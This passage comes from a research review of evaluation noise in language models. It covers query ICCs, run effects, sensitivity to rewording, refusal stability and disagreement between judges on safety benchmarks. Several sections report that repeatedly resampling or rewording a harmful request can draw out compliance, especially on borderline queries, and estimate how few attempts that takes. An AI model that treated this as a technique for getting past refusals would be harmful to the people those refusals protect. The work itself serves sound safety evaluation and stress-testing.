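Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) reported query ICCs directly in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They tested agents (models that can take several steps before they answer), some with web search and some without, and ran nearly all of them 64 times on each question. For FRAMES, where an agent has to combine facts from several documents, they used a random sample of 50 of the 824 questions. They give a range of about 0.50 to 0.71 across models, although their full results include one value of 0.74. On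 GAIA's validation set, which has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, the range was 0.30 to 0.77.

The 0.30 belongs to GPT-4o with web search on the hardest level, which has only 26 questions in this set. It means that about 70% of the variance in single labels came from running the same question again. GPT-4o got 6.6% of these answers right. If it answered a question correctly in one run, its chance of doing so again was

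$$p + \mathrm{ICC}\,(1-p) = 0.066 + 0.304 \times 0.934 \approx 0.35$$

A single run is therefore weak evidence about which of the hard questions GPT-4o can solve. The same calculation gives 91% for GPT-5 on the easiest level, where it got 62.3% correct with an ICC of 0.774.

For the average score, the ICC determines how much reruns can reduce the standard error. If the 26 questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool, one run of GPT-4o has a standard error of about 4.9 points whatever the ICC is. With an ICC of 0.30, 64 runs reduce that to about 2.7 points, but they would barely reduce it if the ICC were near 1.

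A higher ICC can be a misleading sign of consistency, because the ICC is the share of total variance that comes from differences between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues read it as a sign of a more consistent agent, and they recommend replacing an agent only if the new one has both a higher ICC and higher accuracy. On the hardest level, GPT-5's ICC was 0.63, twice GPT-4o's, but the variance between its repeats was also about twice as large (0.094 against 0.044). GPT-4o failed almost every time, so its labels seldom changed between repeats, but its results also differed so little between questions that this small amount of noise made up most of the total variance. A very safe model could get a low query ICC for the same reason, although nearly all its answers get the same label.

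An ICC estimated from only a few runs also tends to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate fell steadily from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues call this regression to the mean. A more specific explanation is that their formula doesn't subtract the leftover prediction noise from the spread of the question averages, a correction that Wang found very important. This omission alone would produce a fall of about this size.

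### Why a run effect of 1% is not the size of sampling noise

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning strategies on one model, and twelve models with plain prompts, running each 30 times on six tasks. It divided the variance of single scores among the task, the system, the question, combinations of these, the run and the number of tokens. The run accounted for 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. A reader could easily take these small shares to mean that running a test again hardly changes the score.

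The run effect, however, measures only how far a whole run's average departs from that system's usual average on the task. Good and bad luck on separate questions mostly cancels out in that average. Suppose a test has 100 questions and every label is an independent coin flip. Sampling noise would then account for all of the variance, but the run effect would be only about 1% of it. The other 99% would be left over after accounting for the run, the questions and the system.

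Potatmitis and colleagues found that 24.8% of the variance was left over when comparing strategies and 26.7% when comparing models. They had already removed the average difference between questions for each system, so the remainder is mostly how much a system's answers to the same question vary between runs. It is a much better guide to sampling noise than the run effect, but it is still imprecise. Answer length also changes from run to run, so some of the variation between runs may have been attributed to token use, which accounted for 5.7% of the variance in the comparison of strategies. Some of the remainder may also come from errors by the AI judge that scored one of the tasks, which can look just like sampling noise.

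This quarter isn't directly comparable with one minus a query ICC, because the total here also includes differences between systems and tasks. It was still enough to affect rankings. On HotpotQA, a question-answering task, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

Run effects can still be large when a problem affects a whole run. On the 12,187 questions of MMLU-Pro, the formula from Zhang and colleagues implies a gap of about 1.2 points between the best and worst of 50 runs of Qwen 2.5 7B, and they report 1.3. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula implies about 1.0 points, but they report 10.0. Random variation that is independent from question to question can't explain a gap that large, so some fault or setting probably affected many answers in the same run. Averaging over more questions would not have removed that effect.

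### How often refusals change

Larsen's experiment with 876 harmful queries is the closest safety counterpart to these studies. Larsen pooled each model's 20 answers to a query, five at each of four temperatures, and defined the query's stability as the share of answers that got the most common label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median stability was 1.0, so for most queries all 20 answers got the same label. But 14.3% of queries had a stability below 0.8, so at least five of their 20 answers got a different label from the most common one.

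Those figures are for one model, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all four models, between 6.7% and 12.0% of queries fell below 0.8, and 18% to 28% got more than one label. Many of these queries only changed between refusal and partial help. On average across the models, 24.9% of queries changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did if partial help counted as a refusal.

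Changes became more common as the temperature rose, although for Qwen 3 8B they levelled off after 0.3. The table gives the percentage of queries that got more than one label in five answers at the same temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 17.2 |
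| 1.0 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

Larsen doesn't report a query ICC, but the figures for Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough estimate. At temperature 1, two answers to the same query got different labels about 12% of the time. The model refused 79% of all requests, so given two different queries, it would refuse exactly one of them roughly 33% of the time. If every change of label was between refusing and not refusing, the query ICC would be about 1 − 12/33, or 0.6. It would be higher if some changes were only between partial and full help. So for this model, the choice of harmful requests matters more than random sampling, even at the highest temperature Larsen tried.

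The models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and came out in 2024 and 2025. Larsen leaves open whether larger models, or models trained for safety in other ways, are equally unstable.

### Repeats at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, rounding differences in the processors can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The rounding can depend on which other requests the processors are handling at the same time.

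Larsen compared the texts of the five answers each model gave to a query at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text all five times for 73.4% of queries, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The labels varied much less than the texts, with Qwen's label changing on only 9.2% of queries.

Potatmitis and colleagues found less benefit from a low temperature. In several combinations of strategy and task, the scores of whole runs spread at least as widely at temperature zero as at 0.7. The possible causes the researchers suggest include how commercial services group requests together and random choices built into the strategies. Many of the strategies also call the model several times per question, so an early difference has more chances to grow than in Larsen's single answers. The two results probably apply to different kinds of system, and one run at temperature zero may not be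 enough to test an agent.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score that the test is meant to estimate. Llama 3.1 8B got 24.8% on MuSR with greedy decoding, but its average over 50 sampled answers was 29.0%. If an application runs the model at temperature 0.7, a score measured at zero may be wrong for that application even if it is perfectly repeatable.

### Why the changes gather in borderline queries

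The softmax formula for token probabilities shows why only some queries flip. Suppose again that an answer can open only with a refusal or with compliance, and that the refusal's number $z$ is higher by 6. At temperature 1, the model opens with compliance about once in 400 answers. If the gap is only 0.5, it does so 38% of the time, and halving the temperature only lowers this to 27%. When the gap is close to zero, even a rounding difference can change the outcome, and the variance between repeats, $P(1-P)$, is largest.

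Larsen found that requests for copyrighted text had an average stability of 0.57, with 89% of them below 0.8, while requests about self-harm had a stability of 0.99. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance about self-harm but may leave it unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted passage counts as harm. The analysis was exploratory, and its numbers are rough. Larsen sorted the queries by keyword, only 15 were about self-harm, and the counts of unstable queries for copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to slightly more than the total for the whole set.

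Within each model, queries with more compliance tended to be less stable, with rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when a model refuses most harmful requests, a query that sometimes gets compliance will usually have mixed labels, while one that never does will probably get only refusals. The correlation therefore adds only a little to the evidence from the topics.

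Because of this pattern, the measured noise depends heavily on which queries the test designers choose. A test of blatant requests, such as how to build a bomb, would probably show very stable refusals. Adding many copyright requests would raise the prediction noise even if the model stayed the same. Any published share for sampling noise therefore depends on the set of queries as well as the model.

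### What an average hides from repeated use

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. The two invented models from earlier both score 30%, but A always helps with the same queries, while B has a 30% chance of helping with any query each time it is sent. If someone sends every query five times, A still helps with 30% of them, but B helps at least once with 83%.

Larsen estimated this risk for the real models. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and query, at least one of the 20 answers fully complied. For half of those combinations, a user would need no more than about two attempts on average to get a compliant answer. The estimate covers only queries that had already produced a failure, and a failure that occurs once in 100 attempts will often not appear in 20 answers.

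In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) looked for such failures with many more repeats. The method, APST, borrows from engineers who stress electronic parts to make faults appear sooner. Broadwater gave 90 queries, five from each of 18 risk categories, to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered every query at temperature zero, first three times, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times. Each also answered every query 50 times at temperature 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

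In the short test, the models' average safety scores ran from about 0.77 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. In the long test, every model had fewer queries with no failures, as expected with more repeats. A query that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of getting through three repeats without a failure, but only a 13% chance of getting through 100. One answer per query is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, but the long test also helps show which queries fail and how often. For example, it can distinguish a 5% average that comes from a few queries that always fail from one that comes from many that fail occasionally.

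The reported failure rates also depended on what counted as a failure. At temperature zero, Gemma gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%. When Broadwater also counted answers that failed to refuse but weren't plainly harmful, the rates were 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting incoherent text as well left Gemma's rate unchanged but raised GPT-OSS's to 7.8%. Broadwater multiplies such rates by the number of requests to predict incidents, which gives 1,262 harmful answers from GPT-OSS per 100,000 requests. That prediction assumes requests like those in the test, and ordinary traffic contains far fewer risky ones.

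A higher temperature didn't always increase failures. In a preliminary run with Gemma on other queries, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at temperature 1. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that harmful answers occurred at every temperature in that run. But in the main test, the failure rates of three of the models changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.8, and that of GPT-OSS fell from about 8% to 3%. Most of that fall must have come from incoherent text, since the rate of other failures was only 1.7% at temperature zero. Greedy decoding can trap a model in repetition, which may have happened here.

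Broadwater treats the failures at temperature zero as a sign that the models behave randomly even at that setting. The 5.5% failure rate doesn't show this by itself, because a model that failed on the same queries every time could have the same rate. Larsen's comparison of repeated labels is better evidence. Still, Broadwater's study is a partial replication from 2026, with different queries and three models that Larsen didn't use. Its models also date from 2024 and 2025, so neither study measures how often the leading models of late 2026 switch between refusing and complying when given the same query again.

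### How few queries can recover a full score

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Although the choice of queries matters a lot, about ten well-chosen ones were enough to recover a model's full score on several of the benchmarks, which reduced the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

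Item response theory comes from the design of school and psychological tests. A common version gives each model a level $\theta$ and each query a difficulty $b_q$ and a discrimination $a_q$, and sets the probability of a safe answer to

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_q(\theta - b_q)}}$$

A query with a large $a_q$ separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it. Once many models have answered every query, the tester knows each query's $a_q$ and difficulty and can choose the next query for a new model based on the model's answers so far. A model that answers a moderately difficult query safely gets a harder one, as in an adaptive language exam.

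Estimating a score of 30% from ten random queries gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Ten chosen queries do much better because models tend to differ in a few regular ways, which can be learned from models already tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained most of the variance between models: how strict they are about refusing, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. A new model's answers to a few informative queries show roughly where it falls on these factors, which makes its remaining answers fairly predictable.

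The result is therefore about differences between models, and doesn't show that queries contribute little variance to one model's score. The ten queries recover the score on the existing benchmark, which corresponds to NIST's benchmark accuracy, but a different set of harmful requests could still give a different score. Ten queries also may not detect how a new system prompt changes a model's behavior, because the difficulty of each query was estimated under earlier test conditions. For example, a system prompt for a pharmacy's help desk might make the model more likely to answer questions about drugs without changing how it responds to other queries.

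Sampling noise could also make such short tests unreliable. Wang argues that a small number of questions can't give a reliable signal when prediction noise is high, and cites earlier work in which item response theory did poorly on capability benchmarks. The method may work better for refusals, since most harmful queries in Larsen's data got the same label every time. But an adaptive test selects queries for which a safe answer and a failure are about equally likely. If those are the borderline queries whose labels change from one repeat to the next, a single answer to each may not be enough.

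## How much comes from wording and format when the meaning stays the same?

Published estimates of how much variance comes from changes in wording, including spacing and punctuation, range from under 3% to over half. Nearly all of them come from capability benchmarks or other tests that don't involve refusals. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies differ in which changes they tried, whether they repeated each one, how they scored the answers and which variance they split into parts.

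### From spreads to shares

Early work reported extreme results. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) varied formatting details such as capital letters, spaces and separators. Messing cites their most striking result, a spread of 76 accuracy points from formatting alone. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) called for evaluating models with multiple prompts in *State of What Art? A Call for Multi-Prompt LLM Evaluation*. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argued that a model's worst score across rewordings is more informative than its average.

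The gap between the scores for the best and worst wordings is hard to compare across studies because it grows with the number of wordings tried. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 3 standard deviations for 10 wordings and about 5 for 100. The gap is also a poor guide to how much an ordinary change of wording affects the score, or whether the choice of questions matters more. Later studies made such comparisons possible by estimating variance components instead.

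### Half of the variance in Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made 15 kinds of change to the questions of six multiple-choice capability benchmarks. They tested six open models from the Llama and Qwen families and two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the largest drop in average accuracy, in percentage points, that any change in each group caused:

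| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level: typos, missing small words, stray spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding: quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added context: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

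Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. An AI judge, which mostly agreed with three human experts, found only five failures in 2,400 samples of the four riskiest changes. Some changes are still severe, such as the typo condition, in which each word had a 50% chance of being misspelled.

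They then split the variance of single labels, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_q(\mathrm{E}_v[Y \mid q]) + \mathrm{E}_q[\mathrm{Var}_v(Y \mid q)]$$

Here $q$ is the question and $v$ is the version of its wording. The first part measures how much questions differ in difficulty after averaging over versions. The second measures how much the label for one question varies between versions. Romanou and colleagues call the second part's share of the total the brittleness score. The score was roughly one half for most of the open models and over 25% for the commercial ones. For a model that answers 75% of questions correctly, a score of one half means that two versions of the same question get different labels about 19% of the time.

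The second part contains more than the effect of wording. In terms of the components introduced earlier, it is

$$\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_{qv}^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

with the version of the wording, $v$, in place of the system prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they couldn't separate the noise between repeats from the interaction of version and question. They therefore describe their prompt share as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

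How far the true share lies below this bound depends on how the models chose their tokens. When Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7, differences between answers to the same unchanged question typically accounted for 30% to 60% of response variance. A study that sampled this way and ran each wording once could therefore attribute half the variance to the prompt even if wording had no effect. Romanou and colleagues assume nearly deterministic decoding and ran Claude at temperature zero, so sampling noise probably accounts for much less of their figures.

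GPT-5's results look odd, though. It lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under ten of the twelve non-padding changes, including spaces around punctuation, a persona and all three kinds of paraphrase, but at most 0.8 points under padding. Similar losses from such different changes might have a common cause, perhaps a difference between batches of runs. Running the original questions a second time would have helped to check this.

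A single change in wording or format altered the order of the six open models on a benchmark in 63% of cases, but without a rerun of the original wording, nobody can tell how often the order would have changed anyway. Even a swap between two neighbouring models counted as a change, and two of the models, both 70-billion-parameter Llamas, were less than 2 points apart on average. Quotation marks and line breaks did have a larger effect than the other changes. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 to 0.67 for these two and 0.80 to 0.91 for the others.

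### Why the same benchmark can give 3%

Romanou and colleagues attributed over half of the variance on two benchmarks, including MMLU, to wording. Messing attributed 2.7% of the variance on MMLU to wording, or 6.1% on the log-odds scale. He analysed 200 questions with four wordings of the instructions, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

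The two studies' results differ partly because they divided different quantities. Messing's 2.7% is a share of score variance, and most label changes on individual questions cancel out when a score averages many questions. In Brittlebench, Claude's average accuracy over the six benchmarks has a standard deviation of 2.1 points across the original wording and the 15 changed versions. That corresponds to only about 0.3% of response variance, even though Claude's brittleness score is over 25%. Nearly all of the brittleness score comes from labels that change on individual questions, in either direction, without moving the average much.

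Messing's figure is also for a score averaged over four wordings, which divides the prompt terms by four. With one wording, the prompt share would be about 10%. If Claude took a 200-question test in one randomly chosen Brittlebench version, the share would be roughly 34% to 50%, depending on how much of the remaining variation is sampling noise. The studies then differ by a factor of three to five instead of about twenty.

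The rest probably comes mostly from which changes each study includes. Messing allows only wordings that meet his strict conditions, such as an unchanged answer format, whereas Brittlebench includes misspelled and padded text. With only the original and the three paraphrases, the standard deviation of Claude's accuracy falls from 2.1 points to 0.2. The average effect of wording would then fall from about 34% of the variance of a 200-question score to under 1%. The model, questions and scoring method are the same in both calculations. Romanou and colleagues warn that a more aggressive set of changes would automatically raise their scores.

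Messing's results would have shown an even larger jump if he had kept a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many answers under that wording were cut off before they reached a letter, and counting them as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. He excluded the wording because it changed the answer format.

One faulty wording can greatly increase the variance between wordings, because variance depends on squared distances from the mean. Suppose four wordings score about 85% and a fifth, which is missing a line of instructions, scores 65%. The standard deviation between wordings rises from under 1 point to about 9, so the variance becomes at least 80 times larger. A tester who reports only the total share of variance due to wording could easily mistake the effect of the missing line for a general sensitivity to wording.

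### When a new prompt asks for something else

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality but 4% of the variance in fluency (the number of ideas) in the same answers. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle and ran each of ten prompts 100 times per model. An automated system rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5.

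| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats | 10.6% | 33.7% |

We can learn little about harmless rewording from the 36%. Five of the ten prompts used a different strategy from the baseline, such as assigning the persona of the most creative person on the planet or telling the model to avoid generic ideas. Three of these five raised originality. Four other prompts made minor changes to phrasing, format, order or spelling, and they produced ideas about as original as the baseline's. So most of the prompt variance came from instructions to produce more original ideas. None of the prompts included an instruction to produce more ideas, which helps explain why prompts accounted for a much smaller share of the variance in fluency.

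The design also rules out a direct comparison with MMLU. There was only one task, so differences between questions, the largest source of variance in Messing's analysis, couldn't contribute to the total. Differences between models did contribute, but a tester who cares about only one model can remove that component. The prompt and its interaction with the model then account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% in fluency. Each originality score is also an average over all the ideas in an answer, typically dozens, so much of the variation between single ideas cancels out. A yes-or-no label on one answer would be noisier, so the prompt would account for a smaller share of its variance.

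A small estimate of the prompt's share of variance can be very uncertain, as it is in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026). Hardy and Kim had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons under several kinds of prompt, and compared the ratings with estimates of how much the teachers' pupils had learned. The prompt's average effect accounted for 2% of the variance in squared error, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 58%. Hardy and Kim read the long upper tail as a sign that prompts are brittle and can occasionally cause large errors. A simpler explanation is that a few kinds of prompt are too few to estimate a variance precisely, as were the five system prompts in the invented pilot described earlier.

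Their estimate for the combination of model, prompt and transcript was larger and more precise, at 14% with an interval of 4% to 17%. The effect of changing the prompt therefore depended on the combination of model and transcript. Label changes in Brittlebench similarly had small effects on average and larger effects on individual questions, but neither study had enough repeats to separate these effects fully from noise.

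### Tone, persona and random seed on value questions

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the effects of wording and random sampling separately. They gave 12 models ten questions from an international values survey, on subjects such as trust, religion and abortion. Other researchers have used answers to these questions to place models on a map of national cultures. To vary the wording, Nguyen and Ahmad wrote 30 system prompts, with ten descriptions of the imagined respondent in each of three tones (standard, friendly and combative). To measure the effect of sampling, they ran one fixed prompt with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices.

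For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of the answers across seeds plus the standard deviation across prompts. Its denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers, which measures the differences that a cultural map is supposed to show. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that could be analysed.

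The formula adds standard deviations rather than variances, so the share of variance due to noise can differ even when the ratio is 1. If all the noise comes from prompts, its variance equals that of the signal and the share is 50%. If prompts and seeds contribute equally, the share is 33%. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a conservative upper bound on the noise.

They describe the seeds' contribution as generally modest, so on these questions the system prompt usually mattered more than sampling. For the open models, this comparison separates the two effects better than Brittlebench does, because they varied the prompt at temperature 0 and the seed at temperature 1. The figures for commercial models are less reliable, because the seed couldn't be varied for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose interface doesn't let users set one.

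The prompts also varied in tone, not only in phrasing. One tone was warm and another was direct and decisive, and a human respondent might answer those differently too. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by only 0.1.

The answer scale also affects how often a model's answers appear to change. When asked to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different number from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts. The standard deviation of its answers was only 1.2, so many of the changes must have been small. With a yes-or-no label, an answer would have counted as changed only if it crossed the dividing line.

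### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) asks whether prompt sensitivity is a real weakness of language models or a product of how testers evaluate them. A scoring rule that accepts answers only in an exact form can mark a correct answer as wrong. For example, if a new wording leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", its measured accuracy falls even though its answer is the same.

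Messing's fifth wording is a clear case of this. Brittlebench probably contains others, because it counted a multiple-choice answer only if the model put the letter inside a specified tag. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Random guessing among four or five options would give 20% to 25%. Confusion alone would not normally lower a score far below that level, so many of the answers probably had no letter inside the tag.

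The tests with open answers support the same conclusion. Llama 3.3 70B solved 54% of school-level mathematics problems with the original wording and 66% after additions such as a persona. A persona is unlikely to improve a model's arithmetic by 12 points, but it could easily change how the model sets out its answer. On the programming test HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Qwen 3 32B's score from 37% to 1%. The models had copied the broken words into their programs, which then failed to run even where the logic was intact. These failures are real, since a user would also get a program that doesn't work, but they are little evidence of whether the model understood the problem.

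Failures to extract an answer don't explain all of the sensitivity, however, at least for badly damaged text. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out every question with such a failure. Typos, missing words and extra spaces still reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. When Claude reasoned step by step before answering, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%, and an AI judge rated the reasoning about 2 points lower on a 100-point scale.

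The subtitle of *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) names another possible cause, prompt underspecification. A prompt is underspecified if it leaves open something that affects the score, such as which labels the model may use or how long the answer should be. A small change in wording can then change how the model interprets the task. Better scoring would not always help, because the model might have done a different task from the one the tester intended.

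Messing's fifth wording also fits this explanation, because it was the only one of the five that left the answer format open. More lenient scoring couldn't have recovered an answer that stopped before reaching a conclusion, but one more line in the prompt probably would have prevented the problem. In Brittlebench, by contrast, the system prompt for the multiple-choice tests always specified the answer format, though some models may have failed to follow that instruction when the question was full of stray characters.

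The fluency results from Haase and colleagues suggest that underspecification produces large differences between prompts mainly when some wordings specify something that others leave open. None of the ten prompts specified how many ideas to produce, and the prompt accounted for only 4% of the variance in fluency (the number of ideas), while the model accounted for 51% and repeated runs for 34%. When every wording leaves the same thing open, the model's tendencies and chance seem to determine the result.

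A tester can distinguish these explanations with a small experiment. First, they read a sample of the answers marked wrong and count how many are correct but in an unexpected form. Then they add an explicit answer format to every wording and rerun the test to see how much of the variance came from leaving the format out. Any variance that remains after both steps, beyond the noise between repeats, is better evidence that the model itself is sensitive to wording.

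### What carries over to refusals

The problems with answer letters should carry over least to safety tests. A judge that reads the whole answer can recognise a refusal in almost any wording, and an answer that stops early often still shows whether the model was going to help. Scoring that looks for a list of refusal phrases can have the same problem, because a reworded prompt might lead the model to decline in other words. A tester who found a large effect of wording with this kind of scoring would need to check it with a person or a model as judge.

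The pattern of small average effects and larger effects on individual queries probably carries over. Like random sampling, rewording should matter most for borderline queries, such as the requests for copyrighted text in Larsen's data. At the other extreme, Nguyen and Ahmad found that Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 system prompts. These were survey questions, not harmful requests, but the result shows that a refusal can stay the same when tone and persona change.

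Another model in their study, AceGPT 7B, refused only some of the time when they asked how important God is. They had first asked about "the role of God" to avoid these refusals. When they used the survey's original wording, the median noise-to-signal ratio for the question across models fell from 1.45 to 0.95, and the inconsistent refusals reappeared. Rewording a question to get more answers can therefore hide the behaviour a refusal test is meant to measure.

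These percentages shouldn't carry over to harmful requests. Messing's 2.7% depends on how much MMLU questions differ in difficulty for the models he tested, and a set of harmful requests could be far more or far less uniform. His analysis of a safety benchmark puts the average effect of wording even lower, at under 0.5%. But in that analysis he varied the instructions to the judges that labelled a fixed set of answers, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would refuse a rephrased harmful request.

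The most direct evidence so far on how rewording affects refusals comes from Xie and colleagues, who turned commands into questions. The largest change in fulfilment was a 13-point drop, about nine times the full range of MMLU accuracy across Messing's four wordings. That drop may be unusual, since it comes from one model out of eight, and Xie and colleagues didn't estimate variance components. Still, it is a reason not to assume that refusal rates are as stable under rewording as MMLU scores.

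Part of that difference may come from how testers decide whether two prompts mean the same thing. On a capability test, a rewording is acceptable if the correct answer stays correct, but a harmful request has no answer key. Someone who asks how a poison works and someone who demands instructions for using it might want the same facts, but the second request suggests a different purpose, and a model has good reason to treat it differently. Even changing a command to a question can make a request sound more like curiosity. Testers who count all such changes as noise will overestimate how arbitrary the refusals are, but if they keep only near-identical paraphrases, they may underestimate how much the score depends on the way users write.

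## How much comes from the judge that labels the answers?

In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark, the choice of judge and its interactions accounted for about 73% of the score variance, while differences between the answers accounted for 21%. The analysis covers only the labelling step, because the tested models' answers stayed the same.

### Three judges and 141 answers

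Messing took 36 queries from the benchmark's demonstration set, with answers from four models, for a total of 141 query-answer pairs. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled every pair as safe or unsafe. Each judge labelled each pair eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. Of the 50,760 labels, about 94% were "safe".

The table shows how each source contributes to the score. It also gives shares of the variance of single labels, mostly from an April 2026 version of the paper:

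| Source | Separate draws in the score | Share of response variance | Share of score variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3 | about 0.8% | 43.8% |
| Query-answer pair | 141 | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Judge and pair in combination | 423 | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Judge and wording in combination | 15 | about 1.1% | 12.4% |
| Wording of the judge's instructions | 5 | under 0.1% | under 0.5% |
| Repeated judging | 50,760 | 28.5% | under 0.5% |

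The shares of response variance for judge, wording and their combination are approximate because they come from working backwards through the variance formula. Smaller sources make up the rest of each column. Both versions of the paper contain a figure of about 44%, but the two figures measure different things. The April figure is the share of response variance that comes from the judges' disagreement about particular pairs. The later figure is the share of score variance that comes from the difference between the judges' average verdicts.

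A judge effect of 0.8% means that the judges' average failure rates have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, which is large relative to the overall failure rate of 6%. One judge could easily report 4% and another 8%, and adding more pairs would not reduce this difference. The combination of judge and wording also matters, because a new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient. This changed individual judges' labels even though the wording's average effect was close to zero.

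With one judge instead of three, each judge term would be three times as large, and together they would make up about 89% of the score variance. The usual error bar leaves out most of this variance. Across all 45 ways of choosing one judge, one wording and one temperature, Messing found that the usual 95% interval contained the average over all 45 only 80% of the time. He projects that using three judges and three wordings would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

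When Messing left out one judge at a time, the combined share of the judge terms stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single judge produced the result. The 43.8% figure is much less certain, because three judges are very few for estimating a variance. If judges' strictness follows a bell curve, the 95% interval for the variance between them runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. Even at the low end, the judge terms together would account for about 60% of the score variance.

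Better judges may not solve the problem. In a smaller test with 24 of the pairs, Messing compared the original judges with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With the newer models, disagreement about particular pairs rose from 23.8% to 60.6% of response variance. He takes this as evidence that the judges really differ about what is safe, and that the weaker models were not simply making mistakes. That seems plausible, but with so few pairs and so many answers labelled safe, one or two disputed answers could account for most of the increase. The judges also had at most 16 tokens for each reply, which left little room for reasoning, and they might agree more often if they could reason before answering.

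In these results, "prompt" means the judge's instructions, and "replication" means having a judge label the same answer again. The small shares for wording and repeats don't measure how the tested models would behave under a different system prompt, or whether they would refuse again if sampled again. They also don't describe AILuminate's published grades, which come from a fixed group of other evaluator models.

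### How judge errors look like other sources of variance

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe answers and misses a share $m$ of real failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the rate it reports is, on average,

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

When unsafe answers are rare, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can flag more safe answers than unsafe ones. In a made-up example, 2% of answers are unsafe ($p$), and the judge flags 3% of safe answers ($f$) and misses 20% of unsafe ones ($m$). The reported rate is then 4.5%, and about two thirds of the flagged answers are safe.

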